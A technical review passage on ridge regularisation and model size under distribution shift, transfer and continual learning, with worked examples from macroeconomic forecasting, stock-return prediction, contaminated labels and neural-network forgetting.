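Model shift favoured large models because they carry over less of the source task. Tuning removes this advantage too. Suppose the source and target weight vectors have the same length and an angle between them with cosine c. Repeating the direction-by-direction calculation shows that the best linear shrinkage is the usual ridge fit to the source task with all its weights then multiplied by c. Its expected error on the target task is

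S − c²(S − E)

where E is the tuned model's error on the source task. Size affects only E, which irrelevant features cannot lower.

With 50 source samples, σ = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.7, the best large model had 585 features and an error of 0.998, compared with 1.095 for a 30-feature model. After this tuning, the large model's error was 0.97 and the 30-feature model's was 0.67. The factor c has to come from target data, but it is a single number.

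If the target weights are longer than the source weights, the fitted weights should be stretched rather than shrunk. In an example from Patil and colleagues with half as many features as samples, little noise, and target weights twice the source weights, the best penalty is negative even though the model is small. Under covariate shift, the best penalty for a small model is never negative, but for a large model it can be if the test inputs vary most in the directions that carry the signal. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the best penalty fell from 1.03 when the test images included every digit to 0 when they excluded threes and fours, and to −0.48 when they also excluded twos.

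The choice of tuning data can also matter. If the signal is spread evenly over all directions, the best penalty is (p/n)(σ²/S) for any distribution of test inputs, so training data are enough for tuning. Otherwise the best penalty depends on the shift. Tripuraneni and colleagues compare tuning on the training distribution with tuning on the shifted one, and find that only tuning on the shifted distribution reliably gives error curves like those without a shift.

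### Finding the penalty from data

S and σ² are unknown in practice, so the penalty has to be estimated. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each sample from a model fitted to all the others and picks the penalty with the lowest average error. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for features of equal variance and large n and p, this choice gives the same error as the best penalty.

Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, replace the search with a direct calculation. For a given training set, the penalty with the lowest expected error satisfies

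L = σ²·[Σ s⁴/(s² + L)³] / [Σ s⁴(v·w*)²/(s² + L)³]

where the sums run over the singular values s of X, and v is the unit vector in weight space that belongs to each. If every (v·w*)² equals S/p, this reduces to pσ²/S. Otherwise the formula takes account of where the signal lies. The procedure inserts a first guess for L on the right, computes a new value, and repeats. Timmermans and Alvarez prove that this converges when the noise is low enough.

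Preliminary fits provide estimates of the true weights and the noise level, and take about as much computation as one extra ridge regression for a small model and two for a large one. On synthetic data, the procedure's error was close to the best possible across a wide range of sample sizes, feature counts and noise levels. When p/n and the noise were high, its error was clearly lower than that of a penalty based on an estimated signal-to-noise ratio. However, the right-hand side is never negative, because the derivation measures error at the training inputs, so the procedure cannot find the negative penalties of the previous examples.

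### Penalising the distance to pretrained weights

Dar and colleagues use a penalty for transfer that pulls the weights towards those of the source model. The ridge formulas for the best penalty and the resulting error also apply here if S is replaced by E, which is now the error of the source model used unchanged on the target task. The best penalty is therefore L = pσ₀²/E, where σ₀² is the target noise level, and the method beats plain ridge regression only when E is below S.

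The earlier transfer example had 50 source samples, 12 target samples, S = 1, a divergence of 0.2 and a noise level of 0.25 on both tasks.

| Features | Exact fine-tuning | Tuned ridge, target data only | Tuned penalty towards source weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

With a tuned penalty, the ten-feature model goes from the worst of the three models to the best, with about a fifth of the 100-feature model's error.

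A poor source model can make this method worse than plain ridge regression. With 60 features, the 50 source samples put the source model close to its own interpolation threshold, and E is 1.72. Even the best penalty towards the source model's weights gives an error of 1.43, compared with 0.85 for tuned ridge regression on the target data. The remedy is to fit the source model by ridge regression too, tuned for the source task alone, which reduces E to 0.57.

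Someone who receives finished models cannot retrain them, but may have several. Boharon and Dar (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models*, penalise the distances to m source models with one common strength. If the source tasks differ from the target only by independent random deviations, this amounts to a penalty on the distance from the average of the models. For large source models that average has an error of

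r²S + (E − r²S)/m

where r is the unfitted share of each source model. In the 60-feature example, a second source model lowers it from 1.72 to 0.88, which is enough to beat plain ridge regression.

Adding models does not remove r²S, the shortfall they all share. Boharon and Dar therefore multiply the source weights by p/n, or by a factor chosen on validation data if n is unknown. For a single model this correction did more harm than good, and the formulas show that, without noise or task differences, it helps only if the number of models, m, exceeds 1 + p/n. With 500 features and 50 samples per model, that means at least 12 models. Their combined training samples would outnumber the features, and least squares on the pooled data would recover the true weights exactly. The correction is therefore useful when the models are available but their training data are not.

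The penalty on weight changes that removed the error floor for long task sequences also has a worst-case guarantee. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, consider noise-free tasks that one weight vector can solve, presented in random order. A penalty that grows over the sequence reduces the average loss after k tasks to order 1/k, the best possible worst-case rate. The best bound they knew for training without a penalty was of order k^(−1/4). The 2026 proof of 1/k forgetting for such sequences narrowed that gap, so noise and conflicting tasks are now the stronger reason to use a penalty.

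### What size still buys

Tuning the penalty removes the benefit of redundant features, but it cannot replace a feature that the model lacks. If M is again the squared length of the omitted weights, the tuned error is M plus the ridge formula with S − M in place of S and σ² + M in place of σ².

In the problem with 50 samples, no noise and 500 equally relevant features, the error with tuned regularisation is 0.998 with ten random features, 0.993 with 40 and 0.90 with all 500. Tuning removes the peak in error, and the largest model still has the lowest error. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the tuned error never rises with model size in a similar setting, where the model is fitted to random projections of the inputs and each new feature is on average as informative as the last.

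The best size is smaller when the features enter roughly in order of importance. The table gives errors as shares of S for the earlier case where the omitted share of the signal is (1 + p/n)^(−a) and the signal-to-noise ratio is 5.

| Exponent a | Best p/n without penalty | Error | Best p/n with tuned penalty | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
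| 3 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.6 | 0.33 |

Hastie and colleagues noticed that with a tuned penalty, the best model size is near p = n, which is the worst size without a penalty. Even at a = 1, where the best model is overparameterised, stopping at p = n only raises the error from 0.83 to 0.84. If the strongest features come strictly first, the small model still does better. In the earlier example with 100 features whose squared weights fall as 1/j², the 14 strongest features give an error of 0.08 with or without a penalty, while the best tuned large model, with 41 features, has an error of 0.22.

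Extra features do harm here because ridge regression penalises all features equally. Richards and colleagues show that the best linear method penalises each direction in inverse proportion to its expected squared weight. With such a penalty, a useless feature would do no harm because its weight would stay at zero. Klishin and colleagues could approximate this penalty because they knew from decades of temperature maps how strongly each pattern varies. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) leaves open how to use the training data alone to build a penalty that beats the equal one in large models.

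Even with tuned regularisation, more features clearly help when every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables. Hastie and colleagues study this case with 20 samples per hidden variable. Each added feature improves the estimate of the hidden variables, and the error of tuned ridge regression falls steadily as p grows, reaching its minimum far beyond p = n. The noise in the features acts as an implicit ridge penalty, so the best explicit penalty goes to zero and the min-norm interpolator does as well as tuned ridge regression.

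## What happens on real data and in neural networks

The true weights are unknown in real data, so researchers compare test errors, and the result depends on which small model they choose for the comparison. Several studies confirm the peak at the interpolation threshold and the second descent after it. Few of them compare the large model with a small one that has well-chosen features and a tuned penalty, where, according to linear theory, the large model should lose much of its advantage.

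### Macroeconomic forecasts

Economic forecasting should suit large models, since the data are noisy, the samples are short and the relationships between variables change over time. *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo, 2026) uses a public collection of US monthly series from 1959 to 2025, with 122 predictors. Each model was fitted to the first 399 months and tested on the next 399. The targets were inflation, real personal income, industrial production and unemployment. The smallest model used only the target's latest value, and larger ones added principal components of the other series, starting with the strongest.

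With 122 series and 399 months, there are too few real predictors to reach the interpolation threshold, so Carriero and colleagues added synthetic copies of the data. They split each series into a part that a few common factors explain and a remainder specific to that series. Each copy kept the common part and replaced the remainder with fresh random noise. The second copy brought the model to 367 weights and the third to 489. For all four targets, the error rose sharply near the threshold, then fell and levelled off.

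This confirms the predicted shape on data that are correlated over time. It is weaker evidence about the value of larger models, because every feature after the 122nd is a noisy copy of an earlier one and adds no information about the economy.

Carriero and colleagues also prove that, as the number of copies grows, the min-norm fit converges to ridge regression on the common parts of the series, with a penalty equal to the total variance of the remainders. In the forecasting models, these common parts are weighted sums of at most 20 factors. The infinitely wide interpolator is therefore a small model with a penalty, similar to the one Kobak and colleagues get by adding random columns.

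The penalty mainly shrinks the weights of weak factors. For example, if the factors explain half of the total variance of 120 standardised series, the penalty is 60. With 120 months of data, a factor that explains 15 per cent of the variance then keeps 97 per cent of its weight, and one that explains 1 per cent keeps 71 per cent.

In the main forecasting test, Carriero and colleagues compared this penalised model with a standard benchmark, ordinary least squares on the same factors. Both models also used the target's latest value. Each forecast from 1969 onwards used the previous 120 months of data or, in a second data set with about 240 quarterly series, the previous 40 quarters.

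One month ahead, the penalised model had the lower error for 92 per cent of the series, but it reduced the root-mean-square error by only about 1 per cent on average. One quarter ahead, it had the lower error for 96 per cent of the series, with an average reduction of 5 per cent. About half of the improvements at the 12-month horizon were statistically significant, compared with 9 per cent of those one quarter ahead.

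The linear formulas suggest that the quarterly gain is larger because the penalty has more noise to remove in the shorter sample. Least squares fits nine weights, one for each of the eight factors and one for the latest value. Its noise term is 0.08σ² with 120 months and 0.30σ² with 40 quarters.

The forecasting test compares two small models, one with a penalty and one without. Neither fits its training data exactly, even in the quarterly data, where the series far outnumber the observations. The test includes no min-norm interpolator. The variances of the weak directions were also too uneven to meet the conditions for benign overfitting at these sample sizes. Carriero and colleagues conclude that when benign overfitting works, it does so by building a good measure of similarity between dates, "not because overparameterization is intrinsically desirable".

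### Stock returns from twelve months of data

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024) makes a much stronger claim for large models. It argues that simple models severely understate how predictable US stock market returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) reproduces the paper's most striking result but disputes what it means.

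Kelly and colleagues started from 15 monthly variables, including the market's return in the previous month. They turned these into as many as 12,000 random features, each the sine or cosine of a random weighted sum of the 15. Every month they refitted the min-norm interpolator to the latest 12 months only, and the forecast set the size of the next month's investment in the market. (Plain regression on the 15 raw variables would already be overparameterised with 12 observations, and close to its error peak.)

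The strategy earned more than its exposure to the market can explain. Its annual information ratio, the average extra return divided by the standard deviation of that return, was 0.296. Nagel obtains the same figure, and 0.255 without a rescaling of returns that can create slight predictability where none exists.

This measure treats large models more kindly than test error does. Multiplying every forecast by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so an investor loses nothing when a large model's forecasts shrink towards zero. The Gaussian test bed shows the effect. Suppose that D equally relevant features share the signal, that D is much larger than n, and that the model uses p of them. By the formulas for missing features, the average monthly profit divided by its standard deviation (the Sharpe ratio) is about

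[S/(S + σ²)]·√(p(n − p − 1))/D for a small model

[S/(S + σ²)]·√(n(p − n − 1))/D for a large model

Among small models, the ratio peaks near p = n/2. It drops to zero at the threshold, then rises until the model includes all D features. With 12 observations and 12,000 features, the full model's ratio is about 70 times that of the best small model, so size does help in this setting, as Kelly and colleagues claim.

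However, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2, where someone who knew the true weights would get a Sharpe ratio above 1 a year, the full model gets only about 0.02. That is roughly a fifteenth of the reported information ratio. The comparison is rough because the random features are not equally important, and a large model can do better if the signal lies in their strong directions. Nagel draws a similar conclusion from Kelly and colleagues' theory, which implies a Sharpe ratio of about a seventh of the best attainable with ten features per observation, while the actual strategy has a thousand.

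Nagel's explanation for the high reported figure starts from the fact that every min-norm interpolator forecasts with a weighted sum of the training labels, which here are the last 12 monthly returns. The weights depend on how closely each past month's features resemble the current month's. With thousands of these random features, the similarity of two months is close to exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their values of the 15 original variables.

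Most of the variables change slowly, so the latest months are the most similar to the current one and their returns receive the largest weights. The forecast therefore follows recent gains, a strategy investors call momentum. When the variables become volatile, all the past months are far from the current one, so the weights shrink and the forecast moves towards zero. The strategy then invests less, whether or not it is profitable.

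To test this, Nagel built a momentum strategy with no fitted weights. It sums the last 12 returns with steadily declining weights and divides the sum by the recent variance of the predictors. A third strategy applies a similarity formula directly to the 15 variables. The table gives the strategies' annual information ratios on the actual data and in two artificial settings.

| Strategy | Actual data | Returns that tend to reverse | Predictors with random sign changes |
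|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 random features | 0.255 | −0.193 | 0.228 |
| Similarity formula on the 15 variables | 0.306 | −0.185 | 0.278 |
| Momentum with no fitted weights | 0.388 | −0.432 | 0.388 |

On the actual data, the fixed momentum strategy outperforms the model with 12,000 features. It also accounts for about two thirds of that model's extra return, and the rest is not statistically significant.

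In the second column, Nagel added an artificial component to the returns so that losses tend to follow gains. The random-feature model still put positive weights on recent returns, and it lost money. Twelve months of data were too few to learn the reversal, because even someone who knew all the past artificial shocks could predict only 7 per cent of the variance of that component. But a model that had only failed to learn the reversal would be expected to break even, so the loss supports Nagel's account, although it falls just short of significance at the 5 per cent level.

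For the third column, Nagel randomly flipped the signs of the monthly shocks to each predictor. This destroys most of any information the shocks contain about future returns but preserves the predictors' persistence and the timing of volatile periods. Performance hardly changed. Nagel acknowledges that volatility might carry some predictive information, which this test would not remove.

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They emphasise that nominal complexity differs from effective complexity and that the interpolator regularises implicitly. In their test with artificial predictors, the strategy no longer worked. Nagel objects that these predictors had constant volatility, so the test removed the volatility timing along with any real information.

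A second dispute is about how to score the small models. Kelly and colleagues measured performance separately for 1,000 random draws of the features and averaged the results. Berk objected that no investor could earn that average. When Buncic averaged the forecasts before measuring performance, the advantage of larger models disappeared. Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many small models is in effect a complex model.

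Buncic also included an intercept in the regression, which Kelly and colleagues had left out. According to *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of university slides on the debate, Kelly and Malamud defend the omission on the grounds that models with an intercept closely follow momentum. If Nagel is right, their model closely follows momentum even without one.

Nagel's evidence is convincing on the narrow point that the model did not learn its strategy from 12 months of data. The effect of window length also supports this. In the linear theory, a longer window should help a model this large if the relations are stable, yet the strategy performed best with the shortest window. Nagel notes that models pricing thousands of individual stocks perform substantially better with 360 months of data than with 12, as expected if they are really learning from the data.

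Neither side has shown how a good small model would compare with the large one. The curve that rises with model size starts from small random sets of features, so it tests the theory's prediction for randomly selected features, not for features chosen by an expert. The fixed momentum strategy is a stronger benchmark, but Nagel designed it after examining the large model's weights, and a forecaster might not have chosen it in advance.

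In *The Limited Virtue of Complexity in a Noisy World* (2025), Cartea, Jin and Shi raise a separate objection, that the predictors themselves contain errors. According to a summary by the Oxford-Man Institute, larger models can predict better with proper regularisation, but performance declines steadily as the errors grow. When only some of the relevant predictors are available, performance also peaks at some model size, and further features reduce it.

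Errors in the predictors are easy to add to the Gaussian test bed. If each feature carries an independent error with variance ν, in training and in testing, the problem is equivalent to one without errors and a signal-to-noise ratio of

S/(σ²(1 + ν) + νS)

With ν = 0.25, a ratio of 5 falls to 2. By the rule for unshifted data, this makes a large model more likely to beat a given small one, but it also lowers the accuracy either can reach.

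### Outliers in the training labels

The linear formulas describe noise by its variance, but real errors are often rare and very large. Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, simulated 50 training samples and between 5 and 5,000 Gaussian features, of which 20 were relevant. In some runs Werner added 100 to a tenth, a quarter or half of the training labels, but kept the test data clean.

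Without contamination, the results match the theory, which predicts that a small model with 20 features and 50 samples does better than very large models when the signal-to-noise ratio is above about two thirds, and worse when it is below. The 20-feature model had the lowest error at ratios of 2 and 5, and very large models did better than all small ones at 0.1 and 0.5.

Contaminating the labels made the small models' errors very large. The min-norm interpolator's error fell steadily as p grew past the interpolation threshold, and for large p the interpolator did better than several methods designed to resist outliers. Werner calls this robustness surprising.

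The formulas make it less surprising because they don't assume Gaussian noise. With Gaussian features, the expected noise term depends on the label errors only through the sum of their squares. For example, shifting five labels by 100 gives a sum of 50,000. The next table applies this to Werner's design with an average signal strength of 20, leaving out the ordinary noise.

| Shifted labels, out of 50 | Small model, 20 features | Large model, 5,000 features | Zero predictor |
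|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 690 | 30 | 20 |
| 12 | 1,655 | 44 | 20 |
| 25 | 3,448 | 70 | 20 |

The large model is far better than least squares on the correct 20 features, but still worse than predicting zero. It is robust because it keeps only 1 per cent of the squared signal and very little of the contamination.

The dilution also depends on the features having mean zero. When Werner gave every feature a mean of 5, the error under label contamination after the peak stayed about as high as that of the small models. The common mean creates one very strong direction in the features, which lets the interpolator fit the average label almost exactly. If half the labels are 100 too high, every prediction is about 50 too high, which adds about 2,500 to the squared error no matter how many weak features there are.

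A robust small model is the natural comparison. Huber regression penalises large residuals less than least squares does. With a tenth of the labels contaminated and a signal-to-noise ratio above 1, its error was lowest with exactly the 20 relevant features. A method that discards the half of the samples that appear least reliable worked with a quarter of the labels contaminated but failed when half were. Werner did not test ridge regression, so the study doesn't show whether a tuned penalty would have protected the small least-squares model. By the linear theory it would have, because a model with the best penalty is never worse on average than one that always predicts zero.

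### Width, noise and conflicting tasks in neural networks

A wider neural network has more weights, but its features are not independent and can change during training. Results from linear models may therefore not carry over, as Mallinar and colleagues found for some shifted inputs.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested their pooled-task results on several network architectures and three image collections: CIFAR-100 (small photographs of 100 kinds of object), ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects) and CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species). They report that the networks' test error followed a similar trend to the linear model's, where noise and conflict between tasks both raise the peak.

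The agreement in the shape of the curve supports the idea that conflicting tasks act like label noise in networks too, but it doesn't show that a wide network beats a narrow one with tuned regularisation.

Lin and colleagues tested their predictions about task similarity and task order on neural networks, including on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and report that both sets of results agreed with the linear analysis. They also changed an existing training method to rely more on recent tasks than on older ones, and its performance improved. The linear formula for a large model likewise gives recent tasks more weight.

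One finding fits the linear formula less neatly. Earlier experiments with two tasks had found the worst forgetting at intermediate similarity, and Lin and colleagues present their tests as shedding light on this. In the linear model, the expected forgetting after two tasks is

(1 − r)(δ² − rS) + rnσ²/(p − n − 1)

where S is the first task's signal strength. This rises steadily with the divergence δ², so a peak at intermediate similarity must have another source, such as a change in which features the tasks share. These experiments varied the tasks, so they provide no test of whether size helps.

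Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, review conflicting evidence on whether wider networks forget less in continual learning. Mirzadeh and colleagues found in experiments that wider networks always forgot less. Wenger and colleagues claimed that this improvement vanishes if training continues to convergence. To reconcile the two, Graldi and colleagues proposed that width helps only if training stops early enough for the weights to remain close to their starting values. Guha and Lakshman showed theoretically that each increase in width brings a smaller improvement than the last.

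The linear formula also shows diminishing returns. For very large p, forgetting is close to (n/p)(δ² − S + σ²), so each doubling of p roughly halves the remaining forgetting. Large linear models forget less even when training on every task runs to convergence, but if Wenger and colleagues are right, networks lose this benefit when they train for long enough.

Taheri and colleagues prove bounds for a network with one hidden layer that learns a sequence of classification tasks. In each task, both classes consist of two opposite clusters of points, so no straight line can separate them. Different tasks use perpendicular directions, so one network can solve them all. With K later tasks, m hidden neurons, and the training time and step size fixed, the part of the forgetting bound that depends on width is proportional to

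K²/√m

Halving this part of the bound takes four times as many neurons. The other two parts do not depend on width, and one of them shrinks only with more training samples, so widening the network eventually stops lowering the bound.

This network can learn its tasks and still forget little, unlike a very large model in the Gaussian test bed, which forgets little but also learns little. Taheri and colleagues give conditions under which the training error on every task and the forgetting on both training and test data become small. The sufficient width grows as d⁸K⁴, where d is the input dimension and K is the number of tasks. Ignoring constants, that is about 1.6 billion neurons for ten inputs and two tasks. As with other bounds of this kind, much smaller networks may do as well in practice.

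In experiments, more training data for later tasks can also greatly reduce forgetting of earlier ones. The Gaussian test bed predicts the opposite for large models and perpendicular tasks, because each additional sample of a later task overwrites another direction in weight space. This difference matters when using the linear formulas to choose sample sizes for a network. The theorem assumes clean labels and compatible tasks, so it does not cover the noisy labels and conflicting tasks for which the linear theory most favours a large model.
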